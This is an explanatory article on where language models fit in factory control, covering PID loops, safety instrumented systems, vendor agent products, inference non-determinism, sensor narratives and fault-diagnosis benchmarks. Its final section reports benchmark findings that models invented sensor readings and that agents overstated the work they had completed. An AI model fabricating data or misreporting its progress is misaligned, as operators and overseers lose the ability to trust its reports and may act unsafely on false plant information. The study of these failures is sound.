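# Language models in industrial control and factory execution: where human or deterministic oversight must remain

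## How a factory is controlled and where language models enter

An industrial control system is the equipment and software that keeps a physical process, such as a chemical reactor, a paper machine or a bottling line, running as intended. It is a form of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or changes physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. Most of it runs on fixed logic, with people supervising from a control room. In the past few years companies have begun to add language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarise alarms, advise operators, suggest process targets, write code for controllers and route maintenance work. Some of the models' output stays on a screen and some can end up moving a valve, so safety depends on the safeguards between the model and the equipment.

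### From a sensor to a valve

To keep a tank of liquid at 80 °C, a factory might run steam through a jacket around the tank and use a valve on the steam line to control how much heat gets in. A temperature sensor sends its signal to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs fixed logic in a repeating cycle. In each cycle, which typically lasts milliseconds, the PLC reads its inputs, runs its program and writes its outputs, including the position of the steam valve. The valve moves, the liquid warms or cools, and the next cycle starts from the new reading. This repeated process of measuring and adjusting is a control loop, and 80 °C is its setpoint, or target value.

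The program inside such a loop is usually a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative). It works from the error, which is the setpoint minus the measured value:

valve opening = Kp × (error now) + Ki × (error added up over time) + Kd × (rate of change of the error)

Suppose the liquid is at 76 °C, so the error is 4 degrees, and Kp is 5 percentage points of valve opening per degree. The proportional term then opens the valve by 20 percent. That term shrinks towards zero as the liquid nears 80 °C, but the tank still needs steam to stay warm, so a controller with only this term would settle a little below its target. The integral term corrects this by growing while any error remains and holding the valve open once the error is gone. The derivative term reduces the opening when the temperature is climbing fast, which limits overshoot. Once an engineer has tuned the loop by choosing the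 three constants, the same starting state and series of readings always give the same valve position.

A large plant has hundreds or thousands of these loops. Together they form the regulatory layer, the fast automatic control that holds process variables at their setpoints.

### The layers above the loop

A PID loop can hold 80 °C or 72 °C equally well, so the supervisory layer has to choose the setpoint. This layer is slower and often acts over minutes. In many plants an operator types in the setpoint, while in others software computes it by model predictive control. This method uses a mathematical model of the process to forecast the effects of different sequences of moves, then picks the sequence that scores best on a stated objective while staying within stated limits. The controller carries out only the first move, measures the plant again and repeats the calculation.

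The manufacturing execution system (MES) sits above this. It is the software that dispatches orders, recipes and work steps on the factory floor and records what was made. For the tank, the MES would store the next batch's required temperature, 72 °C, and log the batch when it was finished. Above the MES, business systems plan orders, stock and purchasing over days or months.

The usual map of a factory's systems is the Purdue model, which Theodore J. Williams and an industry consortium at Purdue University developed in the 1990s. Versions number the levels differently, and some put sensors at level 1 and controllers at level 2. The table follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies.

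| Level | What sits there | In the tank example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors and actuators | Temperature sensor, steam valve |
| 1 | Local controllers, such as PLCs | The PID loop |
| 2 | Local supervision: operator screens and the systems behind them | The screen where an operator sets 80 °C |
| 3 | Site-wide operations: the MES, and historians (databases of past process data) | Batch schedule and batch records |
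| 4 and 5 | Business and enterprise networks | Customer orders, stock, purchasing |

An error tends to reach equipment faster when it enters at a lower level. A mistaken purchase order at level 4 may take days to affect anything physical, and several people may see it first, whereas a wrong output at level 1 moves a valve within one cycle. In December 2025, CISA and its partners described language models as typically working at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant, and older predictive machine learning as typical of levels 0 to 3. Some products that vendors announced in late 2026 bring language models to lower levels.

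### Why the safety system stands apart

Suppose the tank's sensor drifts and reports 76 °C when the liquid is at 95 °C. The PID controller follows its formula and adds steam. A high-temperature cut-out that relies on the same sensor also receives 76 °C and does nothing, so a single fault has both caused the danger and disabled the protection against it.

For this reason, process plants have a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and actuators that is kept separate from ordinary control and carries out safety functions. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, in which a specific hazard cannot cause harm, or keeps it there. Here the system might consist of a second temperature sensor, its own logic unit and its own shut-off valve on the steam line. The valve closes above 90 °C, whatever the PLC is commanding. The safe state in this case is "steam off", but a reactor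 whose contents generate their own heat may need its cooling pump running to stay safe.

Separation also makes the protection easier to verify. Staff constantly retune loops, edit recipes and update ordinary control software. If the safety logic shared that software, engineers might have to verify it again after each change. They can properly analyse a small, separate system that rarely changes. They grade each of its functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, according to how rarely it may fail dangerously.

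If a language model proposes a bad setpoint in a plant whose safety system is intact and independent, the likely result is a spoiled batch or an unplanned shutdown. But the safety system protects only against hazards that someone foresaw and built a function for, and that protection is lost if the model, or code the model wrote, can alter or bypass the system.

### What a language model and an agent are

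A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a prompt, it produces a reply one small piece at a time, usually choosing each piece with some randomness. By itself, it can only produce output such as text. An agent is software that connects a model to tools and runs it in a loop. The model outputs a request, such as one for the last hour of tank temperatures. The software executes the request and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues until the task is finished. A tool can be a database query, a simulator or a command that writes a new setpoint to a PLC. An agent's possible effects on a plant therefore depend heavily on the tools and permissions that engineers have given it. A model with read-only access to a historian is a reporting aid, but the same model becomes something close to an operator when it has write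 access to a controller.

### Five jobs for a model

The least intrusive use of a language model is reading plant data. The model receives a sensor narrative, which describes readings, alarms and logs in words or structured text, and returns a summary or diagnosis. After a pump fails, an operator may face dozens of alarms within a minute, and a model might trace them all to the pump. The model's output does not directly move any equipment, but a wrong diagnosis can still send the operator to the wrong place.

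Advising operators goes a step further, because the output now includes a recommended action. In November 2026 Rockwell Automation (2026), a US maker of industrial controllers, announced industrial computers with graphics processors that can run small language models at the supervisory layer. The models can connect to the company's operator-screen software and give real-time guidance to operators and maintenance teams, who still carry out the advice themselves.

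A model that proposes setpoints returns a target value, such as 78 °C instead of 80 °C to save steam. The model's authority depends greatly on whether that value goes to an operator for confirmation, to a fixed check, or straight to the control loop. In each case, the PID controller remains in place and holds whatever target it receives. A language model would be a poor replacement for the PID controller because it often takes seconds to reply, and the loop needs a new output every cycle.

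When a language model writes controller code, it does its work once, at an engineer's desk, and the code may then run for years as ordinary fixed logic. This keeps the model's randomness out of the running plant, but any mistake that nobody catches will repeat. According to the Spanish-language outlet iProUP, exhibitors at the trade show Automation Fair 2026 favoured having agents propose changes to a controller's program. Engineers then review the changes and test them on a digital twin, a running simulation of the particular plant, before authorising each one.

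The last job is coordinating production work, mostly at levels 3 and 4. An agent might check whether a spare part is in stock, find a technician who is already working nearby and route the work order. In an article on industrial agents, TechTarget argues that they are currently used mostly for coordination rather than for controlling machines. It gives the example of IFS, a software company that bought TheLoops in 2025. TheLoops' agents started out in customer service, and IFS wanted to apply the same approach to maintenance and field service. The physical risk is indirect. For example, if an agent closes a work order too early, a half-repaired machine may go back into service.

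### What vendors announced in late 2026

Rockwell Automation (2026) introduced FactoryTalk Conductor on 21 October and plans to sell it from the first quarter of 2027. An engineer describes a task in ordinary language, and the platform coordinates several agents and programs to complete it. At launch, it will work with four Rockwell products, which cover controller programming, controller emulation, machine simulation and operator screens. Engineers use these products to design and test automation, so the platform will not be closely connected to running equipment at first. Planned links to Rockwell's historian, production-management and maintenance software would connect it more closely.

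By this description, Conductor is allowed to carry a multi-step engineering task across those programs on its own. In a second release a day later, Rockwell Automation (2026) described a future in which agents execute increasingly complex activities while engineers "remain responsible for oversight, validation and critical decisions". Neither release lists the steps that a person must approve or defines a critical decision. Customers can also build their own agents for the platform, so the division of work between agents and people will partly vary from plant to plant.

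Rockwell was more specific about access. On 3 December Rockwell Automation (2026) announced a demonstration in which a Conductor agent writes PLC code on a computer inside the plant, fully offline, using an open NVIDIA model that Rockwell had fine-tuned. A separate program, OpenShell, isolates the agent and gives it access only to the files, networks, credentials and systems that an approved task requires. OpenShell can block and record any other attempt. Because these limits operate outside the agent, they do not depend on the model behaving well. They restrict the agent's access but do not ensure that its code is correct, so a program that opens the steam valve at the wrong moment could pass through OpenShell undetected.

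The agents that Schneider Electric (2026) announced on 22 October with the chipmaker NVIDIA and the server maker HPE come closer to live operations. They run on computers at the industrial site. According to the company, the agent that monitors control systems "recommends or initiates corrective actions" and then verifies the physical result, the cybersecurity agent recommends or executes responses, and the energy-saving agent recommends or implements adjustments. All three may therefore, in some configuration, act without a person. Schneider speaks of keeping people in control of critical decisions but, like Rockwell, does not define them. Nor does it specify when an agent can act and when it can only recommend, which a plant manager would need to know.

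Schneider calls the foundation for the agents proven and cites CMPC, a Chilean pulp and paper producer. CMPC has used Schneider's monitoring system in production for three years. That system reports on the health of controllers, servers and network switches. CMPC may add the agents later, so its experience is currently evidence only for the monitoring.

In Help Net Security's *How AI agents reshape industrial automation and risk management*, Michael Metzler, a cybersecurity executive at Siemens, described agents as tools that work under human oversight and advised plant managers to introduce them in phases, starting with non-critical processes.

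### What companies use in production

Announcements are a poor guide to what plants run. A Rockwell survey of 1,560 manufacturing leaders in 17 countries found that 34 percent of operations already incorporate AI, according to iProUP. That figure covers AI in general, which would include the inspection and prediction models that factories have used for years.

TechTarget says that production use of agents remains limited, citing a 2026 qualitative study that it does not name. Its description fits *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies. The paper covers software engineering in industrial firms, so of the five jobs it bears most directly on writing controller code. It rates each company from 0 to 5 by the most advanced practice the company had integrated into production. Seven companies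 were at level 1, where staff use assistants that the company provides. Four were at level 2, where agents own specific, bounded tasks such as reviewing code or analysing logs. One was at level 3, where several agents divide up a task under human direction. None had reached the levels at which agents build complete software or repair it by themselves.

The sample is small and was recruited through professional networks that favoured people already interested in AI, and the interviews predate that autumn's products. The reasons people gave for holding back are more informative than the counts. Four companies had experimental systems that went beyond what they would put into production. One firm used agents to retrieve product knowledge but avoided AI-written embedded code, which runs inside devices, because it was too hard to review and debug.

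Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues group the obstacles into four categories: scattered information, weak performance on proprietary languages and hardware, confidentiality, and the difficulty of qualifying a tool whose output varies. Rockwell's offline demonstration is relevant to two of them. A local model keeps plant data on site, and fine-tuning may help with proprietary material, though the companies in the study found local models less capable than large cloud models. Neither measure shows how the tool will behave in untested cases.

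Most reported uses were close to code, where compilers, tests and static analysis catch at least some errors automatically. A proposed setpoint or maintenance schedule has no comparable ready-made check. Even for code, the automatic checks could not establish that a program did what its author intended, and every level 2 company had a person verify the output. One company in a safety-regulated field required two people for each code review.

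At another company, experimental agents broke malfunction scenarios into parts, assessed how severe each would be and produced a table of safety requirements, leaving a person only the final evaluation. But the company could not use the system for safety work, because that required documented limits on the tool's behaviour and nobody could supply them. One participant said, "you need to know what are the bugs or the weaknesses in that tool".

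## What non-determinism means and why it matters for control

The company that could not use its agents for safety work had no documented limits on how they would behave. A more common complaint about language models is that the same question can produce different answers. People call both problems non-determinism, but an engineer can fix one and leave the other untouched. It helps to separate four properties:

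- A component is **repeatable** if the same input always gives the same output.
- It is **specified** if someone can state beforehand what it will do in every situation it may meet, at least in the respects that matter for safety.
- It is **bounded** if its output always stays within a known set, whatever the input.
- It is **timely** if it always answers within a deadline.

Lee (2021), in *Determinism*, argues that determinism is a property of our models of systems, not of physical systems, and that it depends on how we define the inputs and the behaviour. A PLC with a timer running may give different outputs for the same temperature, so it counts as repeatable only if the input includes what the program has stored from earlier cycles.

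### What the scan cycle provides

*ESBMC-PLC+* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes the PLC's cycle. The PLC copies all its inputs into memory at once and runs its program using only that fixed copy. It resets a watchdog timer at the end of each cycle, usually within 1 to 100 milliseconds.

The frozen copy helps make the program repeatable. Suppose the tank's temperature rises from 89.9 to 90.1 °C halfway through a cycle. A program that read the sensor twice could act on both values, and its output would depend on when it took each reading. With a frozen copy, the output depends only on the copied inputs and the stored values. If a cycle overruns its time budget, the watchdog aborts it, and many controllers then put their outputs into a preset state, so the effect of an overrun is also known in advance.

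This structure also lets engineers check a specification for all future cycles. For example, a rule for the tank might require the steam valve to close whenever the copied temperature is above 90 °C. Dantas and colleagues use a method called k-induction, in which software checks two things. The first is that the program cannot break the rule in its first k cycles, whatever the sensor readings. The second is that k cycles in a row without a violation can never lead to a violation in the next. If both checks succeed, the rule holds in every cycle. The software can cover all 65,536 values of a 16-bit timer in a single query. At CERN, the particle physics laboratory, an older verification tool found safety violations that manual review had missed.

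Such a proof covers the program and the readings it receives, so its guarantee can still fail if a sensor drifts. It also assumes a particular way of running the scan cycle, because IEC 61131-3, the international standard for PLC languages, does not define how a scan reads inputs and writes outputs. The proofs in *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) follow the practice of two existing implementations.

### Where a model's output varies

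The randomness in a language model's replies comes from the way software picks each token, the word or part of a word that comes next. The model gives every candidate a score, and a setting called temperature, unrelated to the heat of any tank, controls how strongly the random draw favours high scores:

probability of a token ∝ exp(score ÷ temperature)

Suppose "78" has a score of 2, "79" has a score of 1 and all other tokens score too low to matter. At temperature 1 the model writes "78" about 73 percent of the time, and at 0.5 about 88 percent. At zero the software always picks the token with the highest score. Temperature can greatly affect control performance. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) found that one model performed well on a simulated distillation column at temperatures up to 0.6, but much worse at 0.8.

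Setting the temperature to zero and fixing the random seed does not guarantee that a model will repeat its output, although *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that many people assume it does. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test that sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

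The researchers traced the differences to rounding and server load. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers process requests from several users in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the server adds numbers. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can reverse their ranking, and the model then generates the rest of its output from different text. The server would give the same output if every request it was handling were repeated, but a plant engineer controls only one of those requests and so can't rely on getting the same output.

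The model can also change. Providers typically offer access to a fixed version, but according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), they may still change the software or hardware it runs on, or modify the model to alter its behaviour. Some changes are accidental. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded its Claude models' responses in August and early September of that year. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, one bug sent some requests to the wrong servers, and the company took too long to notice the problems.

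Using a model with published weights (the numbers that training produces) does not solve this if another company hosts it. Rosenthal used such a model, kept to one hosting provider and set the model's step-by-step reasoning to off, but the provider's software ignored the setting. A plant that runs the model on its own computers, as in Rockwell's offline demonstration, can decide when anything changes.

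Small changes in wording can matter as much as changes in the model. In Rosenthal's simulation, the model proposed purity targets for the column, and in 6 of 10 runs it abandoned the required product specification. After Rosenthal changed one line of the prompt, this happened in none of 10 runs. The fix was simple, but Rosenthal had to run the system to find the problem. In a plant, the prompt also changes constantly because it includes fresh readings and alarms.

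The time a model takes to decide also varies. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, had a language model set the power of two small laboratory heaters while a fan cooled one of them. Other agents checked each proposal and sent bad ones back for revision. At temperature zero, decisions took between 10.6 and 72.7 seconds, with a mean of 34. Part of the problem was that the heaters kept running while the model revised its answer, so the readings no longer matched its predictions. In their simulation, the researchers could pause the heaters for 30 seconds at a time to let the model catch up, but a real plant keeps running. If a hazard takes one minute to cause harm, the mean delay looks acceptable, but the longest would be too long.

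### Three hard cases

A controller can behave repeatably and still contribute to a death. In January 1997, a mechanic was working inside a blade mill, a machine that scrubs gravel with rotating screws, at a plant in Yakima, Washington. A faulty circuit breaker had cut power to the PLC. When the foreman reset the breaker, the mill started and killed the mechanic. Harsh and Pederson, in *Accident Investigation Report*, name the failure to lock out the mill's power as the primary cause and the PLC's programming as a contributing one. Since a modification three months earlier, the PLC had restarted any machine whose switch was still on when power returned.

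This controller was repeatable, and its output was bounded because a motor could only be on or off. Someone who read the program carefully could have predicted the restart. But Johnson and Bowell point out in *Using Software Development Standards to Analyse Accidents* that the checks after the modification missed it. A prediction of what a controller will do protects people only if someone compares it with what the plant needs.

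That comparison often goes wrong. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), studied 34 control-system incidents for a booklet first published in 1995 and reissued as *Out of control* in 2003. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the primary cause was inadequate specification in 44 percent of the incidents and changes after commissioning in another 20 percent. The chapter on control in *What Went Wrong?*, a book of industrial accident cases, describes an alarm that was meant to warn of a failed firefighting water supply by detecting low pressure. When someone shut off the supply by mistake, water trapped in the pipe kept the pressure up and the alarm did not sound.

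A model with frozen weights, run at temperature zero on a server that removes the numerical differences, gives the same answer each time it receives the same prompt. But engineers have no specification of how it will answer prompts they have not tested, and changing one digit in a sensor reading makes a new prompt. Ten readings with 100 possible values each can combine in 10²⁰ ways, which would take about three million years to test at a million per second. A PLC program may also face too many combinations to test, but its logic is explicit enough for one proof to cover them all. Engineers have no comparable method for a model with billions of parameters. The weights determine every answer, but engineers have to run the model to find out what each answer is. Those individual answers do not establish a general rule, such as that the model never recommends more steam above 90 °C.

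A controller that picks a new steam-valve position at random every second is unrepeatable, but its output is bounded if a mechanical stop prevents the valve from opening beyond 30 percent. If the valve could stay at 30 percent forever without heating the tank above 85 °C, the controller cannot overheat the tank, though it would probably ruin the product. But if 30 percent could eventually heat the liquid to 95 °C, the tank could overheat even though the valve stayed within its bound.

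### The argument against a model in a safety function

The argument that a non-deterministic component must not carry a safety function can be set out as follows:

1. A safety function must act whenever its hazard arises, and within the process safety time, which is the time between a failure and the harm it causes if nothing is done.
2. Before relying on a component for this, engineers need evidence that it will act in time, including in situations they have not tested, and that it will fail dangerously no more often than the required SIL allows.
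3. The evidence can come from analysing the component against a specification or from tests that represent the situations it will meet.
4. Nobody can state beforehand what a language model will do in all those situations, and its answer in a test may differ from its answer in service.
5. Neither kind of evidence is therefore available, so a language model must not carry the safety function.

The argument depends mostly on the lack of specification. Unpredictable variation alone does not disqualify a component. Valves stick and relays fail at random moments, but engineers use them in safety systems because they know roughly how often this happens and what follows. A component that varied randomly could meet the second premise if its chance of failing dangerously were known and sufficiently small, while a perfectly repeatable model could not if its behaviour were unknown.

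Slow replies rule out a model only for hazards that develop quickly. A model that always answered within two minutes would be fast enough for a hazard that took an hour to develop. But limiting the model's outputs to a permitted range would not make it suitable for a safety function, because a safety function can fail by doing nothing, and leaving the steam valve where it is will usually be a permitted output.

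The argument's third premise is the most open to challenge because it allows testing instead of analysis. If a model completed about 3,000 independent tests without a failure, an engineer could be 95 percent confident that its failure rate was below 1 in 1,000. That many tests would be affordable. But the result applies only to situations like those in the tests, and serious hazards are rare and often involve combinations of events that nobody anticipated. The result also applies only to the model and settings tested, so it would no longer apply after an unannounced update.

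*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) identifies the same gap using control theory. It treats a model's mistake as a disturbance to an otherwise stable control loop. If the chance of a large mistake has a known limit, engineers can work out how far the plant might stray. The paper's survey of the field finds that existing work lacks both this limit and a stability analysis built on it. Establishing such a limit for the situations that matter would make the argument against using a model much weaker, even if the model's answers still varied.

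### Would repeatable inference solve the problem?

Engineers can now remove the variation, but doing so slows the model. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 replies to the Feynman prompt were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions, up from 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent for SGLang, an open-source program for running models. With a fixed seed, SGLang can repeat its random draws even above temperature zero.

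Repeatability is useful in a plant. After an incident, investigators could replay the exact prompt and see the same answer. Engineers could rerun old tests after an update and know that any difference came from the update. LMSYS recommended the feature mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

Repeatable inference only guarantees the same answer to the same prompt on the same system. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different graphics processor or software version may still change the numbers. More importantly, if the model misreads a combination of alarms, it will repeat the mistake every time the combination occurs, and the engineers will still not know which other combinations it misreads. Temperature zero can even hide a warning sign, because a model that rates "open the valve" and "close the valve" almost equally would give both answers over repeated random draws, but at temperature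 zero the operator would see only one.

When a model writes controller code, repeatability hardly matters, because engineers can pick one version and verify it before it runs. Du and Chan place offline work that is verified before deployment in the category with the strongest guarantees. The engineers still have to write down what the code must do and check that it does, including after every later change. At Yakima, nobody caught the error in a program that had been changed three months earlier.

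## Reading the plant through sensor narratives

A verified program or a repeatable model can still act on false information about the plant. A language model gets its information only from a sensor narrative, which other software assembles from readings, alarms and logs. Each step in the assembly can drop or distort something important.

### How readings become text

A timber kiln is a heated chamber in which a sawmill dries boards. A temperature sensor inside it produces a continuous signal, which software samples, say, every ten seconds. A three-second spike between two samples is not recorded. To save space, many historians, the databases that store plant data, also store a new value only when it differs from the last one by more than a set amount. A flat line in the stored data may then mean that the kiln's temperature is steady or that the sensor has failed.

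One sensor sampled every ten seconds yields 8,640 readings a day, and a plant may have thousands of sensors, so software usually condenses the data before adding it to the prompt. A ten-minute average of 50 °C can come from a steady 50 °C or from nine minutes at 45 °C and one at 95 °C. Short windows also hide slow changes. A moisture sensor that drifts by 0.1 percentage points an hour is off by 2.4 points after a day, but it drifts by less than 0.02 points in any ten-minute window.

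Engineers can't avoid this by giving models the raw numbers, because models tend to do worse with them. Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues at Hitachi found in *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (2025) that models diagnosed faults best from summary statistics. In *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (2026), prompts with a single row of vehicle readings proved unreliable, since one row cannot show a jump or an instability. The researchers switched to summaries of twenty time steps, with physical units and flags for conditions such as over-temperature. The method in *S2S-FDD* (2026) goes further and turns each series into sentences about its trend, repeating patterns and deviations. In all of these designs, someone must decide what the summary keeps before anyone knows what the next fault will look like.

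The numbers also need labels. "50" could mean 50 °C, 50 °F (10 °C), or 50 percent of an instrument's range. Plants identify each signal by a tag such as TT-4107. An engineer would guess that TT stands for "temperature transmitter", but the digits mean nothing without the plant's drawings. If a technician moves the sensor from the kiln's air inlet to its outlet and keeps the tag, the narrative won't show that the sensor has moved.

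An alarm list records which values crossed their limits, so it omits anything that went wrong while values stayed within their limits. A missing alarm may mean that all is well, that an operator silenced it or that it is broken. If a failed pump sets off sixty alarms and the software passes on only the latest twenty, the model may never receive the first one.

Shift logs can fill some of these gaps, because people write down things that no sensor measures, such as a strange noise or a valve someone left open by hand. But they record only what a tired person thought worth writing at the end of a shift. An entry such as "Kiln 3 OK" may mean that the operator checked everything or just that nobody reported a problem.

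### The same 50 °C in two places

Suppose a model receives the line "TT-4107: 50.0" and has to decide whether anything is wrong. In a timber kiln, 50 °C can be an ordinary drying temperature, but in a cooling system it can indicate a serious fault, perhaps a stopped circulation pump. The line is identical in both cases, so even a perfect model could only guess.

With a description added, the kiln's line might become "air temperature, kiln 3, °C, normal range while drying 45 to 60", and the other "cooling water returning from compressor 2, °C, normal range 15 to 30". A one-line rule could then flag the cooling system without a language model. But the range has to match what the equipment is doing. If kiln 3 finished drying hours ago and should have cooled down for unloading, 50 °C is a fault in the kiln too.

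A false statement about the plant can come from three different errors:

- **A wrong sensor:** the instrument gives a false value and the model passes it on.
- **A misreading:** the value is true, but the model mistakes what it measures or what it implies.
- **An invented reading:** the model states a value that no instrument produced.

These problems need different remedies, but an operator may be unable to tell them apart because each can appear as the same fluent sentence with a number in it.

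### When the sensor is wrong

RISE, a Swedish state-owned research institute, tested AI agents with a faulty sensor in a simulated sawmill. According to a November 2026 report in Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, the agents monitored a timber kiln, diagnosed faults and could request actions within preset limits. A moisture sensor gradually began giving false values, and none of the tested models identified the fault. The false readings led to damaged timber in the simulation, and no alarm went off.

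The preset limits could not have prevented this, because an agent that doesn't notice a problem has no reason to request anything. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, told the magazine that an agent's performance depends entirely on what its tools let it see, and its danger entirely on what they let it do.

How much the result counts against the models depends on what data they had. If the faulty sensor was the only source of information about moisture, nobody could have found the drift from the data. If the agents could also check, for example, how much water the kiln's vents were removing, they had the evidence and missed it. Elektroniktidningen does not report what data the agents had, which models were tested or how many runs there were, and it does not compare the agents with a human operator or a simple statistical check. The test therefore shows that several models can miss a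 drifting sensor while the product spoils, but it provides no failure rate and no evidence that people would have done better.

People can miss such faults. On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery in the United States were restarting a 170-foot tower that separated hydrocarbons. The US Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), describes how they pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours while none came out. The level instrument covered only a five-foot band near the bottom, so it could not track the liquid above that. Its calibration was also wrong for the liquid, which became less dense as it heated up. As a result, the reading fell from 97 percent to 78 percent while the real level climbed to about 158 feet.

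The 78 percent referred to the five-foot band, which put the apparent level at about 8 feet. To an operator, the level looked high but falling. One high-level alarm had gone off early in the filling, but a second, separate one never sounded. The night shift's one-line log entry about the filling did not record how full the tower was. Liquid eventually overflowed and escaped through a vent stack, and the vapour ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

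Other plant data contradicted the level reading. Liquid was going in and none was coming out, so the level had to be rising. But the control system showed the two flows on separate screens and did not calculate the balance between them. A language model that received only "tower level 78 percent and falling" would have had the same falsely reassuring reading as the operators.

The remedy for a wrong sensor is to check it against an independent source, such as another instrument, preferably one that works on a different principle. If two sensors give conflicting readings, at least one is wrong, and with three the software can use the middle value. But three identical humidity sensors in the same hot kiln may age in the same way and drift together, so that all three give the same false reading.

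A calculation from other measurements can also serve as the check. For a tank with straight sides:

rise in level = (flow in − flow out) × time ÷ cross-sectional area

If 1 cubic metre a minute enters a tank with a cross-section of 10 square metres and nothing leaves, the level should rise by 6 metres in an hour. If the gauge shows a fall, the gauge or a flow meter is wrong, or the tank is leaking. Fixed software can do this arithmetic continuously, raise an alarm and add the contradiction to the narrative, so there is no good reason to rely on a language model to notice it. Any gate that checks the model's proposals must also be independent, or it will fail as the tank's high-temperature cut-out did when it shared the drifting sensor.

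### When the model misreads a correct value

Most benchmarks assume the sensor data is correct and measure how well a model interprets it. *FactoryBench* (2026) tested six models on machine signals at four levels. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led on the first three, which consist of structured questions about the signals. At the fourth level, a model has to name the root cause of a fault and write a multi-step recovery procedure. GPT-5.1 scored highest there with only 21.5 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came fourth with 15.9 percent.

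GPT-5.1 had been far behind at reading the signals. The paper conjectures that the model had seen more industrial documentation in training, and so could match a recovery procedure to a fault description even though it interpreted the sensor data poorly. If so, an operator could receive instructions that read like the manufacturer's manual but have little connection to what the machine is doing. Newer versions of both models were available by October 2026 and may well score higher.

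IBM's *FailureSensorIQ* (2025) tests background knowledge rather than the interpretation of live data. Its multiple-choice questions, drawn from ISO standards, ask which sensor would reveal a given failure or which failure a given sensor can detect. *Fine-Tuned Thoughts* (2025) counts 2,667 questions on ten types of equipment, such as pumps, turbines and transformers. The best closed models came close to expert level, but performance dropped significantly when the researchers altered the questions. *Transduction is All You Need for Structured Data Workflows* (2025) explains that the simpler alteration only renames the answer options, while the harder one also rephrases the question. Neither changes the knowledge needed to answer correctly. The drop is a bad sign for plants, where two technicians may describe the same fault in different words.

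Another IBM-led benchmark, *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to daily maintenance work. Its 141 tasks concern four chillers and two air-handling units at a data centre, backed by 2.3 million sensor readings and 11 years of work orders. Agents had to find the relevant data, analyse it and answer a question in ordinary language. A language model graded the results against expert-written descriptions. In the main comparison, the best of seven models, GPT-4.1, completed 65 percent of the tasks. Llama 4 Maverick's score rose from 59 to 66 percent when agents could ask each other for clarification, but that model was also the grader. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the best current models.

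One task is to forecast Chiller 9's energy use, but the stored power readings are 0.0 for six days in a row because the chiller was not running. The correct response is to say so and explain that the data cannot support a forecast. A model that reported a broken power meter, or predicted zero consumption for the following week, would have misread a sensor that was working properly.

Good results on familiar tasks may not carry over to other equipment. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses a competition in which teams improved agents on 11 public tasks and the organisers then tested the agents on 11 hidden tasks about unfamiliar equipment. Among the 13 entries that had to improve how agents carried out a plan, public and hidden scores had a rank correlation of −0.13, statistically indistinguishable from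 zero. Thirteen entries are too few to rule out a modest link, and every team had to use the same older model. Still, a plant manager would be unwise to accept a vendor's score from another site as evidence of how an agent would perform at their own.

The most direct remedy for misreading is to give the model metadata on what each signal measures, where the sensor sits, which unit it uses and what values are reasonable in the current phase of the process. RISE is developing methods for this in OTTO, the project that includes the kiln test. Vinnova's *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026) lists 11.82 million kronor in funding from the Swedish innovation agency and an end date of April 2029. Metadata might not have exposed the drifting moisture sensor, however, because a stated range reveals drift only after the reading leaves the range, unless the metadata also specifies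 which other readings should agree with it.

Metadata does not give a model diagnostic skill either. *OperAItor* (2026), which proposes agents to operate chemical plants during faults, acknowledges that a model with suitably restricted access can still misidentify a fault. Engineers can add a conventional diagnostic program, but then the model has to judge when to believe it. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) tested this on seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In some experiments the researchers deliberately supplied a wrong diagnosis. They also repeated the original question to separate the effect of the bad advice from ordinary variation in the models' answers. The paper's subtitle calls the outcome "unrealized complementarity", meaning that the models did not get the full benefit of combining their own judgement with the tool's output.

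### When no instrument produced the value

A language model can also report a reading that does not exist. In *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) found fabricated sensor readings and equipment identifiers among the failures on IBM's maintenance benchmark. A model writes text that is likely to follow from its prompt, and "the outlet temperature was 47.2 °C" is a likely sentence in a maintenance report whether or not any database returned that number. Invented values tend to be plausible, so a check for unreasonable values will often miss them. Agents may also overstate what they have completed; Patel and colleagues found 122 such cases.

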